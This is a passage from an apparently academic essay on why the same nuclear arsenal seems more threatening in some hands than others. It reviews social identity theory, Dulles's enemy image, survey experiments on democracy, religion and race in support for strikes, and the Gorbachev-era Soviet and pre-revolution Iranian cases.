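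Social identity theory grew out of these results. Hymans (2002) explains in *Applying Social Identity Theory to the Study of International Politics* that, according to the theory, a person has several selves, one for each group he belongs to, from his family to his nation. People want to know who they are at each level and to feel good about it, so they look for flattering comparisons between their group and others. They favour their own group both when they share things out and when they judge motives. This matters for weapons because a missile looks less dangerous to someone who thinks well of its owner's motives.

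### Mercer's realist conclusion

Jonathan Mercer (1995), in *Anarchy and Identity*, used this research to argue against Wendt. In Wendt's story of ego and alter, two states that have never met can become friends or enemies depending on how their first exchanges go. Mercer doubts that they would start out neutral. If people see themselves as one group and the strangers as another, they will already want their own side to do better than the other. Mercer agrees with constructivists that identity shapes what states want, but he also agrees with realists that states will compete, even without a material reason.

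Realists such as Joseph Grieco argue that governments care about relative gains, meaning how much they get compared with others. A boy in Tajfel's study who gives up 12 points so that his group can finish ahead also cares about relative gains, although nobody is threatening him. A government that reasoned in the same way might reject an arms treaty because the other country would gain more, even if the treaty made both countries safer. Mercer allows that such competition can be nonviolent and cooperative.

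The strength of favouritism varies between groups in these experiments. Mercer discusses research in which Polynesian children in New Zealand were more generous to the other group than children of European descent were. Members of low-status groups also discriminate less than members of high-status ones. Most experiments don't specify the groups' ranks, as Hymans points out, but real states usually have some idea of theirs.

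Hymans's main objection is that scholars of international relations have confused favouring one's own group with hostility to others. His example comes from research on why democracies rarely fight each other. Margaret Hermann and Charles Kegley reasoned that if democracies see themselves as a single group, they should be unusually ready to fight non-democracies. Bruce Russett and colleagues found that democracies were no readier to do so than other states, and took this as evidence against social identity theory. Hymans replies that the finding is compatible with the theory, because people can prefer their own group without hating others. But his reply somewhat weakens Mercer's use of the theory, since a mild preference for compatriots could make a government bargain harder over trade without making it afraid of a foreign arsenal.

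Mercer's argument also does not easily explain Wendt's ranking of Britain and North Korea. Both countries are foreign to an American, so a simple division between "us" and everyone else gives no reason to fear one more than the other. Social identity theory can accommodate the difference in two ways. Tajfel and his colleague John Turner held that groups compare themselves only with outsiders they find relevant, so Americans might compare themselves with North Korea more than with Britain. Or Americans and Britons might both belong to a larger group, such as democracies or English speakers. But the theory doesn't explain why people draw group boundaries where they do. Explaining that requires something like the shared history that constructivists describe, or evidence about how each country has behaved.

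### Enemy images

An enemy image is a fixed view of another actor as hostile that shapes how people interpret its new behaviour. In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), the political scientist Ole Holsti looked for one in the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. Holsti coded 434 documents for Dulles's views of the Soviet Union, including how hostile, strong and successful Dulles thought it was, and how good or bad he thought it was overall. When Dulles described the Soviet Union as less hostile, he also tended to describe it as weaker and less successful, but his overall judgement of it hardly changed.

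In May 1956, for instance, the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and suggested that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

Dulles may have been partly right. Nikita Khrushchev did want more workers for Soviet industry, and he was coming to rely on nuclear weapons in place of a large army. Dulles was also speaking in public, and as a secretary of state who wanted to hold an alliance together, he had a reason to play down good news from Moscow. But it's hard to think of anything the Soviet government could have done to improve his opinion, because he took tough behavior as hostility and friendly behavior as a sign that it was in trouble.

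In *Images in International Relations* (1997), Richard Herrmann, James Voss and colleagues proposed that people form an image of another country from three judgements: whether its goals are compatible with their own country's, whether it is stronger or weaker, and how its culture compares. An enemy is a rough equal with incompatible goals, while an ally is an equal with compatible ones. A "colony" is weaker and supposedly inferior. A "degenerate" power is strong but lacks the will to use its strength. In experiments, when the researchers described a country by some of an image's features, people tended to fill in the others to match.

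If this is right, people judge a weapon partly by their existing image of the country that owns it. They might see the same missile as part of a plan of attack if an enemy has it, but as a bluff if a degenerate power does. The "colony" image also resembles the descriptions of foreign leaders as childish that Gusterson collected. An observer who holds that image may worry more about an accident than an attack.

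### How attribution keeps an image alive

People often put too much weight on a person's character and too little on the circumstances when explaining why that person acted as they did. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. In Mercer's account, as Hymans describes it, people make this error selectively with other states, attributing unwelcome acts to a state's character and welcome ones to its circumstances. For example, they would see a rival's decision to build missiles as a sign of its true nature, but assume that it scrapped missiles because it could no longer afford them.

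An observer can reason like this without breaking Bayes' rule. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a rival is hostile, and the rival then cuts its army. If she thinks a benign state is four times as likely as a hostile one to make such cuts, her estimate should fall to 0.5. But if she thinks the rival's economy is so bad that a hostile state would be just as likely to make them, her estimate stays at 0.8.

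The rival then builds new missiles, which she thinks a hostile state would do with probability 0.9 and a benign one with probability 0.3. Her estimate that the rival is hostile rises from 0.8 to 0.92. If she had treated the army cut as evidence of good intentions, her estimate would have risen only from 0.5 to 0.75. Her explanation of the army cut therefore determines whether she ends up more afraid than she was at the start or slightly less.

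If she made a mistake, it was in the probabilities she assigned to each act. A researcher could check whether she noticed the rival's economic trouble before the rival cut its army or only thought of it afterwards, and could ask how she explains her own government's missiles. Benign states also arm in a security dilemma, so the figure of 0.3 may be too low. She should realise this if she thinks her own country builds missiles only because it has to.

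Selective attribution can also explain why an ally's weapons cause less alarm. An American who welcomes a new British missile as protection against Russia will attribute it to the Russian threat, so she won't think worse of Britain. But by the same reasoning, she shouldn't think better of Britain when it does something helpful. Mercer expects states to interpret the acts of both allies and adversaries in the worst light, which makes it hard to explain how the United States and Canada came to trust each other. Perhaps people explain a friend's acts more generously than Mercer allows, as they do for members of their own group.

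### Power and shared identity in the laboratory

Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero (2007), in *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception*, compared the effects of identity and military power in three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States. They varied how strong the participants' side was and how far it shared an identity with the other side. Participants felt more threatened when their side was militarily weaker, as realists would expect, and less threatened when the two sides shared an identity, as constructivists would expect. They were also more willing to cooperate on economic policy when the two sides shared an identity.

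In two of the three studies, power and identity also interacted, so the effect of one depended on the other. In an invented example, being weaker raises the rating of perceived threat from 4 to 8 when the other country has a different identity, but only from 2 to 3 when it has the same one.

Both constructivists and rationalists could explain an interaction like this. Constructivists might cite it as support, since it would mean that military power matters much less between countries that identify with each other. But rationalists who think shared identity is evidence of peaceful intentions should expect it too if they treat perceived threat as probability times harm, because extra harm then matters less when an attack is unlikely. The interaction's absence from one study may be only weak evidence against it, because researchers need larger samples to detect an interaction than to detect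 a simple effect.

Garcia-Retamero, Müller and Rousseau followed up these experiments in 2012, using Russia as the other country and people in Spain and Germany as participants. Mindaugas Savickas repeated the study in Hungary for a 2013 master's thesis, *Influences of Power Asymmetry and Value Similarity on the Perception of Threat*. The thesis reports that the original Spanish and German participants saw less military threat when Russia seemed to share their values, or when their own side was stronger. Similar values could make up for military weakness. Participants saw more economic threat when Russia's values seemed different from theirs, but power made no difference.

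Savickas's own participants were 198 Hungarians aged 18 to 31. They read a paragraph that compared Russia's forces either with Hungary's alone or with those of Hungary and its EU allies. The paragraph also described Russia's values as either similar to the West's or different. The participants then rated Russia's military threat to Hungary from 0 to 10. Similar values again reduced perceived threat, but the Hungarians' views of Russia were harder to shift than those of the Germans and Spaniards.

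The paragraphs may have changed more than Savickas intended. Adding the EU's forces made Hungary's side stronger and also reminded readers that Hungary had allies. The values in question were mainly democracy and markets, so readers who learned that Russia was democratic might have felt less threatened because they concluded it was less likely to attack, rather than because they felt kinship with it. These experiments are good evidence that people are less afraid of countries they think are like their own, but they don't establish why.

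### Does feeling strong make people feel safe?

The political scientist Caleb Pomeroy reports evidence against Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero's finding about weakness. In *The Damocles Delusion*, he argues that feeling powerful makes people see more threats, because it leads them to rely on gut feelings, stereotypes and what they already believe.

In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine that they led a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. He told all of them that there was a 10 percent chance that the neighbour would eventually attack them with nuclear weapons. Some read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and that a strike on the neighbour's nuclear sites had a 90 percent chance of success. Others read that the two countries were similar in power and that a strike had a 10 percent chance of success. Those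 who imagined leading the more powerful country saw slightly more threat, by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was larger among people who already thought that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

He put a similar scenario to 1,434 Americans in May 2024, this time including a version in which the participants' country was much weaker than its neighbour. The neighbour was neither a democracy nor an ally. Participants whose country was much more powerful were more inclined to think that the neighbour had aggressive intentions than those whose country was much weaker, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more in favour of attacking it, by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale.

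Pomeroy found a similar pattern among more influential people, using interviews that other researchers conducted in Moscow in 2020. The 245 interviewees were members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators, military officers, journalists and businesspeople. Those who thought Russia had grown more powerful were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threatening. He also analysed 300 volumes of American government documents from the Cold War. In these, words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong threats were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness.

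Other psychologists agree with Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero. In *Power and threat in intergroup conflict*, Kamans, Otten and Gordijn found that powerless groups felt more threatened, angry and afraid than powerful ones. Sacchi (2009) found that people given an invented international scenario saw less threat from another group when their own group seemed more cohesive.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Military strength normally makes a country safer by discouraging attacks, so someone who learns only that her country is stronger can infer that an attack is less likely and feel less threatened. Pomeroy's participants couldn't infer this, because he told everyone that the chance of attack was 10 percent, however strong their country was. This kept the danger equal for all of them, but it removed one of the main reasons for feeling safe in a powerful country. Outside the laboratory,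 strength could make an attack less likely and also make people more suspicious, and how threatened they felt would depend on which effect was larger.

Pomeroy changed the odds of a successful strike along with the balance of power. A strike with a 90 percent chance of success would reduce the risk of a nuclear attack from 10 percent to 1 percent, whereas one with a 5 percent chance, as in the weak version of the American survey, would reduce it only to 9.5 percent. Participants given the better odds had a good reason to favour attacking, apart from any gut feeling. Some of them may have judged the neighbour to be more aggressive because that helped to justify the attack.

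The Russian interviews don't have this problem, but they can't show that feeling powerful caused the fear. People who believed Russian state television might have thought both that their country was getting stronger and that NATO wanted to harm it. Pomeroy controls for membership of United Russia, the ruling party, but many people who trust the government's account of the world never join a party.

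Another possibility is that confidence has opposite effects on how likely an attack seems and how harmful it seems. *Gulliver's Politics* (Holbrook, 2017) found that conservatives in the United States and Spain were more likely than liberals to suspect Syrian refugees of being terrorists, but also pictured them as less physically formidable. Conservatives' greater confidence that their society could stop terrorism by force helped to explain this. Citizens of a powerful country might likewise think an attack by a weak one more likely but less harmful. The analogy is loose, though, because the study compared people with different politics, not people in stronger and weaker countries.

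Even if Pomeroy is right, a sense of power can't explain Wendt's ranking by itself, because the United States is much stronger than both Britain and North Korea. But it could widen an existing difference. In Beijing, feeling powerful had more effect on people who already expected hostility, so American strength might add to Americans' suspicion of North Korea while hardly affecting how they see Britain.

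### From students to leaders

Most of the people in these experiments will never have to decide whether to go to war. Many were students, and Tajfel's were schoolboys dividing small sums of money. A leader has better information, more practice, advisers who can tell her she is wrong, and much more to lose by misjudging an enemy. But Dulles had all these advantages and still seems to have interpreted almost everything the Soviet Union did in the same way. Pomeroy cites research suggesting that elites and the public think alike in many respects, and that hawkish biases persist when people decide in groups.

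Participants have no existing opinions about invented countries, so if they fear Country B, their reasons must come from the description or from general beliefs about the world. But invented countries also lack the long relationship that constructivists think matters most, and a sentence saying that two countries have similar values is a poor substitute for two centuries of dealing with each other.

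Experiments that use real countries have the opposite problem, because participants already know about them. The Hungarians may have been hard to sway because they knew a good deal about Russia, including that Soviet troops had crushed their uprising in 1956. A foreign minister would know even more, so reading a paragraph would probably change her mind even less. Identity might affect her judgement so strongly that a researcher can't shift it in half an hour. Experiments can therefore show that a mechanism exists and in which direction it works, but they are a poor guide to the size of its effect on the people who control foreign policy.

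Studies of individual leaders have the reverse weakness. Holsti could show how Dulles talked about the Soviet Union, but could not test how Dulles would have talked about a friendlier one. Rousseau tried to make up for this in a 2006 book by combining laboratory experiments and opinion surveys with computer simulations and historical cases. Combining methods helps most when the participants in the experiments and the leaders in the historical cases are making the same kind of judgement. They may not be, because a minister who calls a country a threat may have to explain to her colleagues what she proposes to do about it, while a student who rates a threat from 0 to 10 does not have to act on the rating.

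## Experiments with one nuclear programme and different holders

Britain and North Korea differ in too many ways for Wendt's comparison to show which differences matter. In a survey experiment, researchers can describe the same nuclear programme to every respondent and change only a fact or two about the country running it. If they assign the versions at random, any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the words they changed.

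The best-known of these experiments tested one possible explanation for the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never go to war with each other. The explanation is that voters dislike attacking other democracies. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks had samples of the American and British public read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, which it could then use against any country in the world. Some people read that the country was a democracy and others that it wasn't. The descriptions of its alliances, trade and military strength also varied. Tomz and Weeks then asked whether people would support a military strike against the country.

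Fewer people supported a strike when the country with the nuclear programme was a democracy. *Separate but Unequal* (Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, 2024) puts the difference at 11.4 percentage points in the American sample (95 percent confidence interval 5.9 to 17.0), but disputes the reason for it. Johns and Davies ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found a difference of 13 points in Britain (*Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations?*).

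Tomz and Weeks also examined why people answered this way. People thought that a democracy with the bomb would be less dangerous and that attacking it would be more immoral. These two beliefs explained most of the effect, while expectations about the losses from an attack, or its chance of failing, did not.

A rationalist can easily explain the belief about danger. The scenario left the country's motives unclear, so readers had to infer them from whatever else they knew, and the country's form of government was one of the few clues. The moral belief is harder to explain, because thinking it wrong to bomb a country whose people chose their government isn't a prediction about what that country will do. But the two beliefs may be related. Most people find an attack easier to justify as self-defence, so anyone who thinks a country is less dangerous also has less justification for bombing it.

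Johns and Davies think the result points towards group identity rather than a purely strategic calculation, because the gap remained when Tomz and Weeks varied the country's alliances and military power. This inference is too quick, since someone who knows a country's alliances and military power can still learn something about its intentions from how it chooses its leaders.

### Christian and Islamic countries

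Johns and Davies surveyed 2,075 American adults and 1,276 British ones in early 2010. Their respondents read an invented newspaper story about "Country A", which had around 20 million people. The reader's own government had told the United Nations that Country A was secretly developing nuclear weapons for use against its neighbours, and was making the case for air strikes. Country A had either a democratically elected president or an unelected dictator, and was either mainly Christian or mainly Islamic. The percentages who supported the strikes, when they had to choose between supporting and opposing them, were:

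| | Christian democracy | Christian dictatorship | Islamic democracy | Islamic dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.7 | 45.3 | 47.9 | 53.2 |
| Britain | 29.3 | 40.4 | 40.7 | 41.7 |

Averaged over religion, support was higher against a dictatorship than against a democracy, by 4.7 points in the United States and 6.3 points in Britain. Averaged over type of government, it was higher against an Islamic country than against a Christian one, by 7.1 points in the United States and also 6.3 points in Britain.

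The gap between democracies and dictatorships is about half as large as the one Tomz and Weeks found. Johns and Davies suggest this is because they worked the country's characteristics into a news story, where readers could easily overlook them, while Tomz and Weeks listed them as bullet points. On a seven-point scale of support, type of government had no significant effect in the American sample. Each characteristic explained less than 1 percent of the variation in answers on that scale in both countries.

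Readers' beliefs about whether the weapons programme existed may also have depended on who led Country A. The leader "strenuously denied" the allegations, and readers may have been more willing to believe an elected president than a dictator. Some may therefore have opposed striking the democracy because they doubted that it had a weapons programme, rather than because they trusted it with a bomb.

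In the British figures, type of government made a difference of 11 points for Christian countries but only 1 point for Islamic ones. Johns and Davies conclude that, for many of the British public, a country had to be both Christian and democratic to be spared. However, only about 300 people read each version, so a difference of this size could be due to chance, and the pattern did not appear on the seven-point scale.

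The respondents' own religion mattered in the United States but not in Britain. Among Americans, it was Christians who were more willing to attack an Islamic country than a Christian one. This difference from non-religious Americans remained after Johns and Davies controlled for party, nationalism and authoritarian attitudes. In Britain, Christians and non-believers were equally inclined to make the distinction.

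The American pattern fits social identity theory if Christians see other Christian countries as part of their own group. The British pattern needs a different explanation, because non-believers don't share a religion with either version of Country A. British non-believers may have thought of Christian countries as culturally Western, or they may have inferred from recent wars and terrorist attacks that an Islamic country was more dangerous. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

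### What else the word "democracy" suggests

A reader who learns that a country is a democracy may also assume other things about it. For example, she may picture a European country and oppose a strike for reasons that have little to do with democracy. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) argue in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that researchers often overlook this problem. Two versions of a description are information equivalent if they change only the belief that the researcher means to change, and not people's background beliefs. If they are not, the experiment still measures the effect of the wording, but that may not be the effect of believing that the country is a democracy.

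As an invented example, suppose readers think a democracy has a 30 percent chance of being an American ally and a non-democracy has a 5 percent chance. Suppose also that believing a country is an ally lowers support for a strike by 20 points. Calling a country a democracy would then lower support by 0.25 × 20 = 5 points, even if nobody cared how it was governed. Tomz and Weeks foresaw this problem, which is one reason their descriptions mentioned alliances and trade, but readers could still infer other traits that the descriptions left out.

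Dafoe and colleagues checked for the problem by repeating the experiment and asking people to guess what the country had been like ten years earlier. Both groups should have made similar guesses if the word "democracy" had conveyed nothing about the country's background. But according to Rathbun and colleagues' summary of the results, people who read "democracy" were more likely to think that the country was wealthy, Christian, mostly white, a military ally of the United States and a significant trading partner.

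These guesses don't necessarily reflect prejudice. Dafoe and colleagues propose that survey respondents are roughly "realistic Bayesians", who know which characteristics tend to go together in the real world and revise their beliefs accordingly. They point out that people who rely on stereotypes would also violate information equivalence, though in a different way.

They tried three remedies. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Specifying more details helped, but only with beliefs about those details and closely related ones. The third remedy was to write a story in which chance determines the characteristic of interest. For example, a researcher might describe a country where a coup against an elected government either succeeded or narrowly failed. This tended to make all the background beliefs more similar, but a country that has just survived a coup is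 not a typical democracy, and readers may worry about who will control its weapons next year.

How much these inferences matter depends on the question. For a study of whether Americans react differently to the same programme when a democracy has it, everything they infer from the word "democracy" is part of the reaction. Johns and Davies defend their own experiment on these grounds, arguing that the effects are no less real because people read a good deal into the labels. But explaining why Americans react differently requires separating the inferences from one another.

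The problem is worse when researchers name real countries, although such experiments look more like Wendt's example. Johns and Davies describe earlier work by Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Penny Visser, who varied which country was the aggressor in a conflict. The aggressor was Iran, Russia or Israel in one experiment, and North Korea, China or Japan in another. Americans were most willing to use force against the least democratic countries. But Japan, unlike North Korea, is rich, a treaty ally and a trading partner as well as a democracy, so this result could have many causes.

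### Does race explain the effect of democracy?

Rathbun and colleagues argue that race accounts for much of Americans' reluctance to attack democracies, because Americans who read "democracy" tend to picture a white population. They expect this tendency to be strongest among ethnocentric people, who feel that their own group's culture is superior. If they are right, these experiments would support Gusterson's charge that racial prejudice shapes Western views of who can have the bomb.

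Their argument can be drawn as a diagram with three points. The first is the description of the country as a democracy or not, the second is the reader's belief about whether its people are mostly white, and the third is her support for a strike. One arrow runs from the first point to the second, and another from the second to the third. A separate arrow runs straight from the first to the third, and represents every way in which democracy could matter apart from race. In symbols:

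total effect of democracy = α × β + γ

Here α is how much the word "democracy" raises the belief that the country is mostly white, β is how much that belief changes support for a strike, and γ is the effect of the direct arrow. Race explains the effect only if α is positive, β is negative, and their product makes up most of the total effect.

Rathbun and colleagues ran two surveys of American adults in 2022, with 1,626 people in the first and 2,659 in the second. They reused the scenario from Tomz and Weeks, but told everyone that the country was mainly Christian, had little trade with the United States, was not its ally, and had forces half as strong as the American forces in the region. In the first survey, a third of the respondents read nothing about race. The rest read that the population was either predominantly white or predominantly non-white. The second survey left out the white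 version. People rated their support for a strike from 1 to 5, and describing the country as a democracy changed the average rating as follows:

| | Race not mentioned | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| Second survey | −0.56 | not included | −0.31 |

In the second survey, the effect of democracy was 45.1 percent smaller when the country was described as non-white than when the description didn't mention race. Rathbun and colleagues call this a "racial penalty", but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.52 points in the direction they predicted to 0.02 points in the opposite direction. Relative to the original effect, that is a range from a reduction of about 93 percent to an increase of about 3 percent.

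Tomz and Weeks replied the following year in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (2025). They were defending their own earlier finding, but they relied mainly on their critics' data and on the tests their critics had planned before running the first survey. They conclude that the evidence supports neither of the two links in the racial route.

They examined the first link, α, with the data from Dafoe and colleagues. Among people who read about a democracy, 16 percent thought it likely that most of the population was white, compared with 6 percent of those who read about a non-democracy. Calling the country a democracy therefore made people more likely to think it was mostly white, but most still didn't think this was likely.

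A difference of 10 percentage points is also too small to explain much. If α is 0.1, β would have to be −3.1 for race to explain the whole effect of −0.31 in the first survey. Support can vary by only 4 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so a β of −3.1 would mean that people wanted to bomb almost every non-white country and almost no white one. A more plausible β of −0.5 would explain only 0.05 points, or about a sixth of the effect. This calculation is rough because the two numbers come from different surveys and because someone could move from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" without being counted in the 16 percent.

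People might also not think about race at all until a researcher asks. Dafoe and colleagues had invited respondents to list at least five characteristics of the country, and some did so before seeing any question about race. Tomz and Weeks had these answers coded by two people who did not know which description each respondent had read. Nobody mentioned skin colour, and fewer than 1 in 20 used a geographic or ethnic word such as "Western" or "Middle Eastern". Tomz and Weeks accept that people may have associations they are unaware of or prefer not to write down, and suggest using tests of implicit bias to look for them.

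Rathbun and colleagues tested the second link, β, by comparing people who read that the country was white with those who read that it was non-white. They had predicted that people would be less willing to attack a white country, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). This comparison would reveal a bias even in people who were unaware of it. Among the same respondents, describing the country as a democracy lowered support for an attack by 0.25 points (p = 0.02), although everyone had been told its race.

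However, an insignificant result doesn't show that race has no effect. About 1,080 people read a version that mentioned race, which is enough to estimate the effect of democracy to within about 0.2 points. The precision for race should be similar, so the survey could easily have missed a racial effect half as large as that of democracy. Some respondents may also have guessed the researchers' purpose from the words "predominantly non-white" and given the answer that seemed less prejudiced.

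### What should happen when the country is white

The two sides also disagree about what the first survey should have shown if race were the explanation. The effect of democracy was −0.31 whether the description said the country was white or didn't mention race. Rathbun and colleagues argue that this supports their argument, because if people already assume that a democracy is white, telling them so shouldn't change the effect.

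Tomz and Weeks point out that this ignores the non-democracies. If people assume that a non-democracy is non-white, then telling them it is white should lower their support for striking it. Suppose that only race matters, and that average support for a strike is 2.7 against a white country and 3.0 against a non-white one. When the description doesn't mention race, people picture the democracy as white and the non-democracy as non-white, so democracy appears to lower support by 0.3. If they are told that both countries are white, support is 2.7 for both, and if they are told that both are non-white, it is 3.0 for both, so the effect vanishes either way. The effect of democracy in white countries should therefore have fallen to zero, but it didn't fall at all.

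This seems to me the most damaging point against the racial explanation, though the estimate is again too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction. Race could still play a different role if Americans give a non-white country less credit for being a democracy. The effect of democracy would then be large for white countries and small for non-white ones, which is roughly the pattern in the table. In statistical terms, race would be a moderator, which changes the size of the effect, rather than a mediator, which explains why the effect occurs.

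Tomz and Weeks note that the design used by Rathbun and colleagues can't tell mediation from moderation, even with a clear result. The result was also unclear, since the difference between −0.56 and −0.31 in the second survey fell just short of significance (p = 0.07) and the corresponding difference in the first survey was much further from it (p = 0.56). But moderation would matter a good deal for Gusterson's argument, because it would mean that Americans apply a double standard to democracies, with elections reassuring them less about a non-white country's weapons than about a white country's.

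Rathbun and colleagues' strongest evidence is their findings about ethnocentrism. In the first survey, describing the country as a democracy lowered support by 0.52 points among the more ethnocentric half of respondents and by only 0.09 among the rest. Among the more ethnocentric half, the effect disappeared when the country was non-white. They also reanalysed the 2013 data from Tomz and Weeks and found that Americans with stronger anti-immigration views distinguished more sharply between democracies and non-democracies.

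Tomz and Weeks reply that the racial part of this pattern is fragile. They tested whether information about the country's race changed the effect of democracy more among ethnocentric people than among the rest, and the difference was significant in only one of three comparisons. The pattern disappeared when they instead measured ethnocentrism with two questions from the first survey that Rathbun and colleagues hadn't used, about attitudes to other ethnic groups. Ethnocentrism also wasn't randomly assigned, so ethnocentric people may differ from the rest in many other ways. Even if ethnocentric Americans do care more about whether a country is a democracy, they may simply see democracies as more like their own country, which social identity theory would predict without any reference to race.

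Both sides also analysed large collections of English text with a computer model that places words close together if they tend to appear in similar contexts. Rathbun and colleagues found that words for democracy were much closer to words such as "white" and "european" than to words such as "non-white" and "non-european". Tomz and Weeks replaced both lists of racial words with words from the American government's racial and ethnic categories, and found that words for democracy were closer to the Black and Hispanic words than to the white ones. Because the result reversed with a different choice of words, it isn't good evidence for either side.

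Tomz and Weeks have shown that democracy reduces Americans' support for a strike even when they know the race of the country's people, and that the existing data don't support race as the main explanation. Their results don't rule out that race affects how Americans see a foreign nuclear programme, and the second survey gives some reason to suspect that it does. A larger survey with white and non-white versions of both kinds of government could settle the question. Johns and Davies provide clearer evidence of bias against Islamic countries, but "Islamic" has the same problem as "democracy", since it may also suggest a region, a race or a particular country such as Iran.

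### Supporting a strike and feeling threatened

The main question in all these experiments is whether people would support a strike, which differs from how threatened they feel. Suppose a strike has a probability s of destroying the programme, and perceived threat T is the probability of an attack times its harm. The strike then removes s × T of expected harm. A person who weighs only these things should support the strike if s × T outweighs its drawbacks, including lives lost and the wrong she thinks it would do. So someone who thinks it worse to bomb a democracy may oppose a strike on one even if she finds its weapons as threatening as a dictator's.

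The American and British results suggest that support for strikes can differ considerably between publics even when perceived threat does not. In the Johns and Davies experiment, support was higher in the United States than in Britain, by 10 points for strikes on a democracy and about 8 points for strikes on a dictatorship. Both gaps are larger than the difference between support for striking a democracy and a dictatorship within either country. Americans may have felt more threatened by Country A, but the story gave them no more reason to, and the danger it described was to Country A's neighbours. More likely, Americans are more willing to use force or more confident that their air force would succeed.

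The experiments that measured perceived threat separately are therefore more relevant to Wendt's ranking. Tomz and Weeks found in 2013 that people saw democracies as less threatening, and that this was one of the two main reasons they opposed attacking them. Rathbun and colleagues report from their second survey that being a democracy did much less to make a country seem unthreatening if its people were non-white. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute that race affects perceived threat, but the survey had no version in which the country's people were white, so it can't show whether a white democracy would have kept the full benefit.

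Even these answers may partly reflect what people think of a strike. Someone who has just said whether she favours bombing a country has a reason to describe the threat in a way that justifies her answer. Researchers can randomly vary what people read about a country, but not how much people fear it. They therefore know that describing a country as a democracy changes both perceived threat and support for a strike, but they are less sure that the first change caused the second.

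Many respondents also reacted to the programme itself, whoever was running it. When Country A was a Christian democracy, which is as close to a friendly holder as the experiment came, 41.7 percent of Americans still supported air strikes. Far fewer should have done so if people cared only about what kind of country held the weapon. But a Christian democracy whose leader is in a dispute with one's own government is not a friend in Wendt's sense, and Rathbun and colleagues told all their respondents that the country was not an ally. The experimenters also could not easily have asked the same question about Britain's arsenal, because the question concerned a strike to stop a country from building its first bomb and Britain already has hundreds.

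## Historical cases in which relationships changed and weapons did not

Countries sometimes go from enemies to partners, or the reverse, while their weapons stay much the same. If the perceived threat changes too, the weapons can't be the reason. These cases have an advantage over survey experiments because they involve real governments making decisions about real weapons. But the changes in relationship aren't randomly assigned. Better relations usually come with new evidence about intentions, and often with a new common enemy, so a rationalist can nearly always explain the change in perceived threat as well.

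### The Soviet arsenal under Gorbachev

The Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, a year after Gorbachev came to power. Roughly 10,000 of these were strategic warheads, carried on missiles and bombers that could reach the United States. This part of the arsenal, which most directly threatened Americans, had hardly changed by September 1990, when it had 10,271 warheads under the counting rules of START, the arms treaty that the two countries signed in 1991.

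Western leaders talked about it very differently, though. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but when a reporter in Moscow reminded him of this in May 1988, he said he had been talking about another time, another era. In November 1990, NATO and Warsaw Pact members jointly declared that they were no longer adversaries. (The Warsaw Pact was the Soviet-led alliance.) A year later, NATO's new strategy described the threat of a full-scale surprise attack on all its European fronts as effectively removed. Governments that wanted good relations with Moscow had a reason to exaggerate how safe they felt, but they also cut their defence budgets in the following years, which they were unlikely to do just to maintain good relations.

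A rationalist would point to Gorbachev's concessions. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 medium- and shorter-range missiles, while the United States destroyed 846. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The next year he let the communist governments there fall. Kydd's 2005 book treats such concessions as costly signals, since a Soviet leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks and that territory. After several such concessions, even a very suspicious observer should have changed her mind about Soviet intentions.

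The concessions also reduced the harm that the Soviet Union could do to Western Europe, so only the strategic warheads provide a clean test. Americans faced about as many of these in 1990 as in 1985 and seem to have worried about them much less. This is strong evidence against the idea that people judge a threat by the number of weapons. It does little to help us choose between Wendt's explanation and the rationalists', because Gorbachev changed the relationship through the same acts that revealed his intentions.

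Better relations didn't remove every fear. Although an attack seemed less likely after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American officials worried more that someone might steal or sell its warheads, and Congress began paying to secure and dismantle them. In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other. Since either side could have aimed them again within minutes, a rationalist should have learned almost nothing from the agreement. It mattered mostly because it confirmed that the two governments no longer saw each other as enemies.

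### Iran before and after the revolution

In the 1970s Iran was an American ally, and its shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, wanted to buy eight American nuclear reactors. Henry Kissinger, who oversaw the negotiations as Secretary of State, told the *Washington Post* in 2005 that Iran had been "an allied country", that the sale was "a commercial transaction", and that he didn't think proliferation had come up. If he remembered correctly, Iran would be almost perfect evidence for Wendt, because the United States later treated the nuclear programme of a hostile Iran as one of its gravest security problems.

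But declassified American records of the talks, published by the National Security Archive (2009), contradict him. In 1974 Defense Department officials observed that the reactors would give Iran the ability to produce hundreds of nuclear weapons. State Department officials worried that terrorists might seize nuclear material if the Shah's government collapsed, and that "an aggressive successor to the Shah" might want the bomb to dominate the region. The CIA didn't entirely trust the Shah himself. Its analysts had "no doubt" that Iran would build nuclear weapons if he was alive in the 1980s, had the necessary facilities, and saw other countries build them.

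The main dispute was over reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Gerald Ford's administration insisted on a say in any reprocessing of American-supplied fuel. In 1976 it offered to buy the used fuel back, and Kissinger planned to do so every time so that Iran could never exercise its right to reprocess. Jimmy Carter's draft agreement of 1978 ruled out reprocessing in Iran. The Shah complained that neither France nor West Germany would make such demands. He said he had no interest in a reprocessing plant, but a Pentagon official drew a bull next to the statement to show disbelief.

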